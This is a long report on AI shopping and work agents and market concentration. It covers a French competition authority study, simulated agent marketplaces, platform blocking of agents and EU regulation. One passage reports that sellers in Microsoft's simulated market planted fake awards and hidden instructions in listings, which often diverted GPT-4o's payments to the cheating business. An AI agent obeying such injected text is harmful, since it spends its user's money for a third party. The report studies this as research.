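The leading firms aren't necessarily secure either. The news article that the opinion cites for the figure was about ChatGPT losing its majority of the market for the first time. Google said that Gemini's monthly users had risen from 400 million to more than 900 million in a year. Shares also vary a lot by country and measure. When the Autorité de la concurrence announced the inquiry, it listed visitors in France for September 2025, with 21.6 million for ChatGPT, 2.8 million for Gemini, 1.5 million for the French company Mistral's assistant, 1.3 million for Perplexity and no entry for Anthropic.

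The authority attributes the concentration to agents being easy to build but hard to distribute. A newcomer can rent a model from a larger company or download a free one, but it then has to reach users who already have Copilot in their office software or Gemini on their phone, and pay computing costs that rise with every request. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown large without owning a phone operating system or a search engine, though OpenAI had a big head start.

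Many people use several agents at once, which limits the power of any one agent. But an agent that remembers a user's purchases and tastes makes better suggestions, and the user can't easily take that history to a rival. Similarly, freelancers can't easily take their Upwork reviews to another platform.

In an experiment between 20 and 30 May 2026, the authority also asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions from would-be buyers about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. It followed up with 200 questions about specific offers and prices for the electronics and appliances. It recorded which websites each agent consulted and which it cited.

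The two agents drew on very different sources. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the first set of questions but cited it in 1.0% of its answers. It consulted Wikipedia for 32.0% and cited it in 3.5%. Gemini's most frequent source for the same questions was YouTube, at 19.4%. When asked for specific offers, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the French retailer Cdiscount 62.5%, far more often than ChatGPT did.

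A shopper who checks ChatGPT's citations would therefore learn little about Reddit's role. The omission may not be deliberate, since an agent may read a forum to find out which kettles exist and then cite a review for the details. Still, the omission makes it hard for a kettle maker to know why an agent passed over its product. Sellers can also plant comments in a Reddit thread much more easily than on a price-comparison site.

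The authority warned that the results have no statistical significance and only illustrate how agents worked at the time. It sent its questions through the companies' developer interfaces rather than their apps, where a user's history might change the answer. The experiment is still useful because outsiders can repeat it with the code and data that the authority published. Amazon sellers have no comparable way to see which pages and prices Amazon's software consulted before it chose the Featured Offer.

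The opinion ends with six non-binding recommendations. Authorities should apply existing law fully before writing new rules, and should prefer guidelines to legislation. They should also watch large companies' investments in rival agent developers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and the criteria by which agents rank what they recommend. The European Commission should consider whether the Digital Markets Act ought to cover the cloud marketplaces through which businesses rent AI models. Public bodies should help users compare agents and should test the agents themselves. The last two recommendations are for the industry. Companies should let users move their data between agents, large companies should open their services to outside agents, and purchase protocols should be written openly so that no dominant firm controls them.

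Opening services to outside agents would bear directly on Amazon's ban, which came two months later, but Amazon earns billions from adverts and has little reason to open up voluntarily. Monitoring agents' ranking criteria is likely to matter more than open protocols, because a shop can be connected to an agent that never recommends it.

### How much do people buy through agents?

The largest figures for AI shopping are counts of questions, such as an estimate cited by Jones that ChatGPT handles 50 million shopping queries a day. Far fewer people click through to a shop. The web-traffic company Similarweb counted about 47 million visits from AI tools to online marketplaces in the year to May 2026, more than to any other kind of retailer. At 50 million a day, ChatGPT would handle about 18 billion shopping queries in a year, nearly 400 for each of those visits. The comparison is rough because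 the two figures may cover different countries and the marketplace count leaves out other kinds of shop, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

AI traffic to retailers is growing quickly. Visits from AI tools to American retail sites rose by nearly 400% in the first quarter of 2026, and Shopify reports an eightfold rise in a year. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over the 45 days after the release of Muse and similar agents. Cheq has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells software that verifies agents. Agents also still made up only a small fraction of the traffic, and a hundredfold rise could mean, for example, an increase from one visit in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

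The French authority estimates that AI agents make under 5% of visits to online shops in France and expects their share to reach 20% to 25% by 2030. None of these figures measures purchases that agents completed.

Jones argues that marketplaces will gain most, because their large catalogues and many reviews suit the way agents choose, and because agents learn from each purchase to recommend them again. The Similarweb figures are consistent with this, but marketplaces also get a lot of ordinary traffic. The figures would show that agents favour marketplaces only if marketplaces had a larger share of visits from AI than of other visits.

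The closest figure to actual sales comes from a PYMNTS survey. About 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent purchases made with its help ended on Amazon's own website. Some of these shoppers may have used Amazon's assistant, and the rest presumably asked a chatbot what to buy before buying it on Amazon. Amazon's software therefore still chose the seller for most AI-assisted purchases in the survey, even if a chatbot helped choose the product.

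## Experimental markets run by AI agents

AI agents still handle few purchases from start to finish, so there is little field evidence on markets where software makes all the choices. Researchers have instead built small marketplaces in which AI agents choose suppliers or hire each other through a shared matching system. Researchers can then change one rule at a time and see where the work or money goes.

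### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each have their own AI agent. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. It searches, sends messages, receives offers and pays for one.

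An order is worth twice the average price of the items if it meets all of the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. If the dishes cost $10 on average, a customer who pays $9 for the right meal is $11 better off, but one who required live music and bought the same meal at a restaurant without it is $9 worse off.

When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible overall result for customers. They did worse with ordinary keyword search. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about things not listed on the menu.

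The agents were much worse at comparing offers. Depending on the model, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors (60% against 13.3%).

Position in the search results mattered far less than the order in which offers arrived. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list. Taking the first of several identical offers does not harm the customer, but the customer overpays when a restaurant that replies in one second and charges $12 beats one that replies in three seconds and charges $9. Businesses would then gain more from faster replies than from lower prices, and a platform that carries the messages could pick the winner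 by delivering one reply slightly sooner.

Lengthening the search results from 3 businesses to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. A likely reason for the losses is that a longer list contains more poor matches, some of which reply early, and the agent accepts an early reply. The 44% figure probably overstates the problem for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

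These results give a platform a good reason to show agents only a short list of options, and the platform decides who is on it. Agents would then be unable to do what many people hope they will, which is to weigh hundreds of options where a person looks at five.

Some sellers in the experiment also cheated by putting fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business. The businesses were all invented. The agents also had no memory of earlier purchases, so they couldn't learn to avoid a quick but disappointing seller.

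### Fifty shippers with the same favourite

In the Microsoft market, each customer wanted something different, but demand can concentrate much faster when many agents want the same thing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight platform on which 50 shippers (firms with goods to move) chose among 20 carriers (trucking firms) for 30 days. Each day, each shipper's agent read a list of carriers with their prices, ratings and daily capacity, and ranked three for its one load. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the carriers followed a formula that raised their prices when they had to turn loads away.

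When all the agents used GPT, the most popular carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day. The agents couldn't have been copying each other, because they couldn't see each other's choices. In one set of carriers, agents built on each of the three companies' models most often picked the same firm, which was the cheapest of the very reliable ones.

The platform had only displayed the list. Human shippers given the same list would spread their orders out because they differ in their habits, their past dealings and how far down they read. Fifty copies of a model with nearly the same instructions evaluate the same facts in nearly the same way, which economists and computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture.

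Each carrier could take only about two to four average loads a day, so most of the first day's requests to the most popular carrier went elsewhere. Its price then rose, and in one run its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. The three most popular carriers together had 79% of first choices on the first day and 42% to 46% at the end of the month, depending on the set of runs. Random choice would have given them about 18%.

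Newcomers benefited from the overflow. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four unlucky early reviews. It carried 81 loads that month and finished with a rating of 0.84. Shippers paid for this correction, because the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and their surplus, the value of the service minus its cost, halved. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite still lost most of its share by the end of the month. It lost share mainly because its trucks were full, and rising prices mostly sped up the loss.

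The length of the list also affected concentration. If the platform shows each shipper 5 of the 20 carriers at random, each carrier appears on a quarter of the lists, so even a unanimous favourite gets only about 25% of first choices. If it shows all 20, the favourite can get all of them. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share stayed between 26% and 31% for lists of up to ten, then rose to 40% at fifteen and 43% at twenty. With Gemini agents, it reached 51%. With Claude agents, it stayed between 25% and 31% at every length, and nobody has explained why.

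Showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day cut the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and raised shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. Carriers lost less than shippers gained, because combined surplus rose from 0.63 to 0.76 as trucks carried loads that would otherwise have gone unserved. This remedy is unusually cheap, since a freight platform probably already has the information.

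Mixing the three companies' models had a much smaller effect, lowering the top three carriers' share from 46% to 41%, which could be due to chance. The companies' models mostly agreed on the favourite, so most orders can still go to one seller in a market with several AI suppliers. Keeping the list in a fixed order or displaying each carrier's popularity had no clear effect either. With only five runs for each of these changes, the experiment could have missed modest effects.

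All 50 agents shared one prompt template and differed only in their stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Real firms would write their own instructions, and Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day pile-up as an upper bound. The study also had no human shippers for comparison. Many people might also choose a carrier that is both cheap and reliable, but probably not three-quarters of them at once.

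### Workers that can be copied

A company that runs an AI worker can start another copy in seconds, while a trucking firm can't expand its fleet that quickly. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and 80 of them prefer the same worker. A trucking firm with room for ten jobs turns away 70, and its rivals do those jobs and earn reviews. An AI worker can take all 80 at the same price and collect 80 reviews, while its rivals share 20. Full trucks broke up the favourite's lead in the freight market, but AI workers face no similar limit unless computing power runs short.

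Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig market to study this. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one skill. The platform gives each bid a score and then adds a little randomness:

score = R^0.6 × (b/p)^0.4

R is the agent's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, b is the client's posted budget, and p is the agent's bid. If an established agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids the whole budget, a newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about 49% of the budget to get the same score. The newcomer can build a reputation this way, but must work for about half pay until it does.

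Chiu and colleagues measured how unevenly work was divided among agents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types because the platform tracked reputation separately for each type, so a leading translator had no head start in coding. When they raised the number of jobs an agent could do at once from one to eight, inequality rose sharply with few types of job and much less with many.

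The agents in these concentration tests acted at random and weren't language models. They all started with the same skill, and practice at one type of job didn't help with another. A real AI model that is best at coding may well be best at data analysis and spreadsheets too. Copies of it could then lead in most categories at once, and a variety of jobs would protect its rivals much less than in the simulation.

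A separate test used eight language models and two fixed strategies. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, won 15.0% of the market and GPT-5 won 14.2%, compared with an equal share of 10%. But no agent could take more than three of the roughly 16 jobs in a round, which limited each to about a fifth of them. GPT-OSS-120B got close to that limit by undercutting other bidders, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget.

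Agents earned less when the platform published the previous round's winning bids. They undercut each other, and late in the game the average winning bid was 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when the bids were not published. This moved money from workers to clients, and agents also tended to spend less time training. In the freight market, by contrast, publishing spare capacity left the two sides better off in total.

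A platform could limit concentration by capping the number of jobs per worker, but an owner could get around the cap by registering the same model under many names. Chiu and colleagues suggest giving agents with weaker reputations a better chance of being matched. Copying can also help a challenger, because a rival AI model that is nearly as good can offer to do all the work at once at a lower price, whereas a new taxi firm is limited by the number of cars it has. The challenger's main obstacle is the incumbent's reputation, which the platform's scoring rule can make more or less important.

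In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) let 25 agents hire each other for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. Five agents ran on each of five models, including small versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and each agent had one of five private sets of skills. Over 24 rounds, trade became less concentrated and spread across more pairs of agents. After computing costs, completed tasks earned 1.58 times as much as when agents did all their own work.

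The varied skills in Diagon may explain much of this, in line with Chiu and colleagues' result on job variety. However, Diagon is a weak test of copying because the market copied the wealthiest agent only once every six rounds, so there were at most four copies in a run.

When Liu and colleagues told the agents which model they were dealing with, trade between different models fell sharply, and work quality did not improve. In a real market, this shift would help the company whose models the most buyers use, regardless of the quality of its workers. Buyers could also hold back up to half the agreed price after seeing the work, and they underpaid for 14% of the work that met the standard.

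### When rankings and product descriptions adapt to each other

The freight platform and the gig market followed fixed rules, but a real marketplace changes its ranking to earn more, and sellers rewrite their listings in response. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform decides how much sellers' payments affect the ranking and which product gets a badge. Sellers choose how much to pay for position and how heavily to load their descriptions with keywords and persuasive framing. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most, without ever communicating.

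Harm is measured by consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Surplus averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers described their products honestly. When only the platform learned, surplus fell by 27.0%, because the platform began selling the top places. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because better sellers had higher profits per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. These two effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but surplus fell by 37.1% when both sides learned. Paid ranking put worse products where the agent was most likely to choose them, and the sellers' wording then made the sale more likely.

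The ranking rule had the largest effect. With the platform's rule held fixed, the sellers' tactics still helped shoppers when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and did serious harm only when payments decided it completely. Affonso calls the joint effect vertical tacit collusion, because a platform and its sellers end up exploiting the same weakness without any agreement. Cartel law would be a poor tool here because it usually requires an agreement, but rules on fair ranking, such as those in the Digital Markets Act, do not.

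The size of the harm depends heavily on the shopping agent, which is a formula rather than a live language model. First place in the ranking adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05 on quality and price combined, so quality and price barely affect the agent's choice. If it ignored position and badges, it would choose almost at random and earn shoppers a surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get in the version where both sides exploit the agent. Shoppers do well in the honest market mainly because the platform points the agent to the best product.

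Affonso based the strong preference for top positions on another experiment, in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models made 77% of their choices from the top half of a page. Bansal and colleagues' best models showed no such preference among three businesses, and list order made no clear difference in the freight market. If newer models judge products on their merits, most of the harm disappears. In a version without the biases, the extra loss from both sides learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

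The platform in the model also earns money only from sellers' bids, not from commission on sales, and no shopper ever leaves, so it loses nothing by recommending bad products. A platform that risked losing customers would sell fewer of its top places. Amazon is closer to the model than a new marketplace would be, because most of the Amazon shoppers researchers asked said they would stay even if it favoured its own products.

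### From simulations to live markets

The simulations are more useful for identifying causes than for predicting market shares. A favourite can win only the jobs where it appears on the buyer's list, so list length would also limit its share on a real platform that showed buyers random lists. Shared favourites should also appear wherever many buyers give the same model similar instructions. But a real shipper that repeatedly failed to find carriers for its loads would change its agent's instructions within days, and real carriers would set their prices to attract AI customers. Real jobs also involve unclear requirements and disputes over whether the work is finished.

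None of these markets had a rival platform, and the freight simulation covered only a month, so they can't show whether a platform would have lasting leverage.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on the company's Slack, a workplace messaging system, without checking back with the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged the goods in one of them. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that agents for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, made 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

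People with more advanced models got better deals, and those who did worse didn't seem to notice. Someone who doesn't realise that their agent is bargaining badly has no reason to replace it, whereas sellers on Amazon know when they have lost the Featured Offer. But the deals were between colleagues and averaged little more than $20, and people might check more carefully if they were buying a car.

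Sites where AI agents do paid work appeared in early 2026, alongside OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Chiu and colleagues list ClawGig, Dotblack, ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ. Some let agents advertise services, as freelancers do on Fiverr, and others post bounties, or rewards for finishing a task. New agents can join easily and the sites check them only lightly, so clients have little to judge an agent by until it has a record of work.

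StartClaw's *ClawTasks quick start* (2026), an unofficial guide, explains how bounties work on ClawTasks. Someone posts a task with conditions for accepting the result. An agent claims the task, puts down a deposit, which discourages it from dropping out, and submits the work for approval. In early February the site was offering only unpaid tasks.

AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace* is still a test version and pays in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. New agents can start tasks worth up to $100 without the buyer's approval. After three ratings, an agent that averages below three stars needs approval for every task. Newcomers start on easier terms here than in Chiu and colleagues' simulation, where they have to halve their price. The site's page showed one task waiting for a buyer to act.

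Larger numbers are reported for the agent economy as a whole, but they are poor evidence of how much work agents do. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), more than 13,000 agents registered on the Ethereum blockchain on launch day, and activity there then dropped quickly. By 13 May, only 29.3% of the agents on Ethereum had a valid registration file, compared with 83.3% on the BSC blockchain and 26.9% on Base. Many of the agents without a valid file are probably placeholders.

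Payment counts are no more reliable. x402, the most widely used system for payments by agents, has recorded hundreds of millions of payments. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who benefits from a high count can inflate it almost for free. A middleman covers the transaction fees, and the public record doesn't show who controls the paying account, so one person can pay themselves thousands of times.

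One feature of the registries could weaken a platform's hold on its workers. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains that the public ledger records clients' feedback under the agent's registered identity. Unlike a freelancer on Upwork, an agent could in principle take its record to another site. The new site would still decide how much that record counts in its ranking, and would have good reason to be careful while fake clients are as cheap to create as fake payments.

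## What agent marketplaces could mean for concentration

Most predictions of who would gain lasting power in a real market run through AI agents fall into three groups. Agents could free sellers from today's platforms, become the new platforms, or be shut out by the old ones.

Each outcome would change the highest fee a platform can charge in a different way. In the earlier calculation, a seller earns 10 on a sale before fees, a rival channel charges 2, and s is the share of customers who would follow the seller there. The highest fee is 10 − s × (10 − 2), or 5.2 when s is 0.6.

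### Agents that compare every seller

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents' main economic promise is to lower transaction costs, such as the time people spend finding, comparing and bargaining. An agent can ask fifty shops for a quote almost as easily as one, and it can bargain for months using only computing power. If every shopper had such an agent, nearly all of a seller's customers would find it wherever it sold. With s at 0.95, the highest fee falls to 2.4, barely more than the rival charges.

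Shopping agents could draw sales away from dominant marketplaces only if they can see prices on every site and choose for the shopper rather than for whoever pays them. Sellers must also be free to charge less where fees are lower. Many Amazon sellers aren't, because they risk losing the Featured Offer if they charge less elsewhere. An agent that finds the same lamp at the same price on Amazon and on the seller's own site has no reason to send the shopper away from Amazon.

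Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected easier comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues explain why. When products differ, better search helps shoppers find one that suits them, and they then care less about paying extra for it. Shops also made their prices harder to compare.

The case for agents is stronger where firms profit from people's mistakes, as phone companies do when customers pick a contract that doesn't match their usage. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes how Williams-Sonoma, an American kitchenware chain, sold more of its existing bread maker after it introduced a larger, more expensive one. The larger model would not sway an agent that compared only price and features.

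But agents also make mistakes, such as taking the first offer in Microsoft's simulated market. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that such mistakes can distort prices for everyone unless they are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on the same model may well make correlated mistakes, since the simulated shippers' agents mostly picked the same carrier.

### One assistant for everything

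In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect separate agents for email, groceries and travel to merge into one digital concierge. By default, they argue, this concierge will be a "platform agent", which a large company controls and runs in its own interest. After several years it would know its user so well that switching would mean worse service. ChatGPT can already refer to a user's past conversations, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history.

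The seller would then pay its fee to the assistant, and s would be the share of the assistant's users who would find the seller some other way. If s were one in ten, the highest fee would be 9.2.

That share would vary a lot between sellers. A shopper who asks for a Lego set by name will look elsewhere if the assistant can't get it, but few would notice if an unknown kettle maker were missing. The highest fee is 3.6 when s is 0.8 and 9.6 when s is 0.05. So an assistant that controlled access to shoppers would have the most power over small and new sellers, the ones Shopify's president expects agents to help.

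Kapoor and colleagues also expect people to lose some of the ways they now bypass platforms. For example, an Airbnb guest can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but a guest whose assistant handles every booking may never think of it.

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, made a similar case in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026). In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) sets out the institute's argument that a dominant agent could charge shops excessive commissions and favour partners and advertisers. Google, Meta and Microsoft can also promote their agents through products that people already use, and Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. These counts don't measure how many people keep using the agents.

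Colville accepts that the danger is much smaller if users can easily switch agents. Many people currently use several, which should help keep fees low. Shahidi and colleagues give another reason to expect low fees. Human agents can charge a percentage of a sale partly because good ones are scarce, whereas software can be copied without limit at almost no cost.

Low copying costs don't guarantee low fees, though. Google can answer one more search for very little, yet it raised advertisers' prices for years because few of its users also searched on Bing. An assistant's provider could do the same if each person relied on only one assistant.

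### When one intermediary controls the bids

The highest-fee calculation treats the seller's price as fixed. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when the seller and the intermediary both choose their prices. In the model, one seller has one item, and each buyer privately knows what it is worth to them. A single intermediary decides which bids reach the seller, and it sells one buyer the exclusive right to dictate those bids.

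If one buyer controls which bids reach the seller, no auction the seller designs will earn more than a fixed price would. Suppose two buyers value an item at 90 and 70, and the seller runs an auction with a minimum price of 50 in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bids arrived, the seller would get 70. But if one of the buyers controls the bids, that buyer forwards only their own and pays 50.

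The intermediary then adds its own charge. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Selling directly, the seller does best by asking 50. It sells half the time and earns 25 on average. With an intermediary in between, if the seller asks p, the intermediary earns most by adding (100 − p)/2. The buyer then faces a total price of (100 + p)/2, and the seller's average revenue is

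p × (100 − p)/200.

The seller's average revenue is highest when p is 50. The buyer then pays 75, of which the intermediary keeps 25, and buys only a quarter of the time. The seller's average revenue halves to 12.5 and the intermediary earns 6.25, so together they earn less than the seller did alone.

The seller can lose far more when buyers' values vary enormously. In one example, about half of buyers value the item at between 1 and 2, but a few value it at thousands. The seller could earn 1 on average by selling directly. The intermediary does best by charging buyers ten times whatever the seller asks, because it gains more from the few high-value buyers than it loses from the rest. The seller then keeps less than a tenth of what it would earn by selling directly. When values are less extreme and follow the same pattern for every buyer, a seller who sets a suitable fixed price first is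 guaranteed at least 23% of its direct-sale revenue.

Whichever of the seller and the intermediary sets its price first has a large advantage. If everybody knows that the buyer will pay 100, a seller who moves first can ask 99 and leave the intermediary 1, while an intermediary that moves first can charge 99 and leave the seller 1. In the example with values from 0 to 100, the seller's revenue falls from 12.5 to 6.25 if the intermediary commits to its charge first. A large assistant that announced one standard commission for every shop would be moving first.

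The model has no rival intermediary and no way to buy directly, so it describes a market where s is 0. Google's ad exchange controlled most bids from small advertisers, but it kept about 20% of the price, while the model's intermediary keeps a third when the buyer pays 75. Publishers could also sell their space on other exchanges. The model is therefore better evidence of what happens if shoppers have only one route to a seller than of what today's assistants could charge.

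### Platforms that keep agents out

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user on any site, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent can use data that outsiders don't have and needs no setup, but it may ignore offers on other sites. The paper also says platforms might refuse access to all agents but their own. A year after the paper appeared, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse while promoting Alexa for Shopping.

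Blocking agents keeps s from rising. Suppose letting agents in would raise s from 0.6 to 0.95. The highest fee would drop from 5.2 to 2.4, and the platform's income from 100 sales from 520 to 240. If the platform instead blocks agents, suppose 20 of the 60 customers willing to shop elsewhere leave. Of the 80 who remain, 40 would follow the seller, so s is 0.5 and the highest fee rises to 6. The platform earns 480, twice as much as if it had let agents in, despite losing a fifth of its customers.

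The earlier estimate that Amazon needs about 65% of blocked shoppers to return included only lost commission and advertising. Agents would also put pressure on fees, which gives a platform another reason to block them. The calculation would change if a rival used the 20 departing shoppers to attract more sellers, because more of the remaining customers would then be willing to leave.

A platform must also be able to keep agents out. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity weakened one legal means of doing so, but an agent that Amazon keeps trying to block will often be too unreliable for ordinary shoppers.

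If agents do get in, platforms lose some of their power over sellers, but the agents could gain it. Bostoen and Krämer's *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* distinguishes two risks for the Digital Markets Act (DMA). A phone maker or rival agent could shut out new agents, or a powerful agent could become a gatekeeper and steer customers unfairly. Rules that solve only the first problem could make the second more likely.

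### Do competing models mean competing assistants?

Competition between AI models is intense. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Prices for a given quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price level rose from two to eight in about three years, and developers stay in that group for only a few months.

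Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. According to 2023 figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips, which train and run most AI models, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. These figures are old, and the OECD notes that concentration alone doesn't prove a competition problem. But the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few newcomers can match that, so most will have to rent computing power from companies that also sell AI products.

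Competition between models only partly carries over to assistants. A software company can often switch models with small changes to its code, but a person who switches assistants loses what the old one had learned about them. Defaults also matter more to people than to software companies. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) lists what an assistant needs from an Android phone to work well, including a way for the user to call it up, information about what the user is doing, and permission to act inside other apps, all of which Google controls.

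Apple illustrates the difference between having a good model and having users. It relies on Google for AI models, according to a 2026 white paper by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), but it decides which assistant comes with an iPhone. Colville notes that Apple has long struggled to make its assistant, Siri, work properly, so controlling the phone doesn't guarantee a good assistant.

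Cheaper models also don't guarantee lower commissions. If an assistant's costs fell by 80%, as model prices have, the commission it needs to break even on a $40 kettle would fall from the earlier 3% to 0.6%. The assistant could still charge as much as before if sellers had no other way to reach its users. The OECD also warns that agents use far more computing per task than chatbots do, so the saving may not appear.

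In the spring of 2026, three companies held 84% of the market for agents and chatbots. They competed with each other, but the dozens of other developers had much less effect. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, adds that if AI investment collapses, the dominant firms could absorb their weaker rivals, as happened with railways. Several competitors depend on investors who expect large future profits, so their number may shrink even if their models stay good.

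### Loyal agents, portable histories and open protocols

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in a private cloud. A loyal agent would recommend the $40 kettle over the $50 one if it suited the shopper better, whatever commission the shops paid. Competing loyal agents would also raise s, because they would look wherever the seller's terms were best.

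These agents need capable models that no platform can withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want more open-weight models, which anyone can download, and public funding for computing power. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes neutrality rules for companies that supply models to businesses they also compete with. Without such rules, a small company with a better shopping agent could lose access to its model just as it began to take customers from the supplier's own assistant.

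Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers of agent advocates would face the same temptation to take money from sellers. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an agent always follows its user's interests. Their proposed safeguards include credentials that certify an agent's duties to its user and clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for fraud. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would perform only one function. Card networks are a reason to doubt this, since they do little more than handle payments, yet shops find it hard to refuse them.

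*Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a June 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, proposes requiring agents either to work for their users or to make clear that they work for a company. Disclosure is easier to enforce than loyalty, but it helps only if people act on it, and most of the surveyed Amazon shoppers said they wouldn't. Regulators could check loyalty directly by asking an agent the same questions many times while changing only the commission that shops pay.

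Portable histories would make it easier to leave an assistant. If users could move their records of purchases, preferences and conversations to a rival, s would rise because more people would try a second assistant. This should work better for shoppers than for freelancers, because a new assistant can usually rely on a record that a customer is allergic to wool, while a freelance site has good reason to distrust reviews from elsewhere. Some of what the old assistant learned may exist only in its model of the user, though, and an export of the raw records wouldn't include that.

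Open protocols help mainly against platforms that keep agents out. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) discuss the Model Context Protocol, a shared way for AI systems to connect to other software. They argue that an authorised agent needs guaranteed permission both to read a user's data on services such as Gmail and Slack and to act there. Without permission to act, it could find a flight confirmation but couldn't send an email to change the booking. Kapoor and colleagues would go further and consider banning large platforms from blocking agents. Such a ban would push s up at Amazon, but by itself it wouldn't stop an agent from selling its recommendations.

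### Extending the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to listed types of service, which include search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that it is far from certain that the act covers AI agents, because their business models differ from those of the platforms it was written for.

The act works better where a company it already covers builds an agent into its products. According to Bruegel, the European Commission drafted measures in April 2026 that would require Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own, free of charge, with a final decision due on 27 July. Bostoen and Krämer found the act "surprisingly well-suited" to this near-term risk. They also recommend that Google share search data with virtual assistants, because the current duty covers only search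 engines. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* also points out that an agent with gatekeeper status would have to guarantee data portability.

The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants as "virtual assistants" immediately and to investigate whether the list needs new categories. The Commission decided in its 2026 review that the act needs no amendment for now.

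On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI must now assess the risks of its search function, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. These duties could help outsiders detect biased recommendations, but they don't include the DMA's rules on fair ranking. Still, the DMA also covers search engines, so the decision makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT falls outside every category on the DMA's list.

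ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues for caution about strict rules now, because they could discourage experiments with products and business models that are still unsettled. It argues that a model doesn't become much more useful to one person because others use it, so AI markets may not tip towards one winner as social networks did. It also takes the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that the old platforms can't simply extend their dominance into AI.

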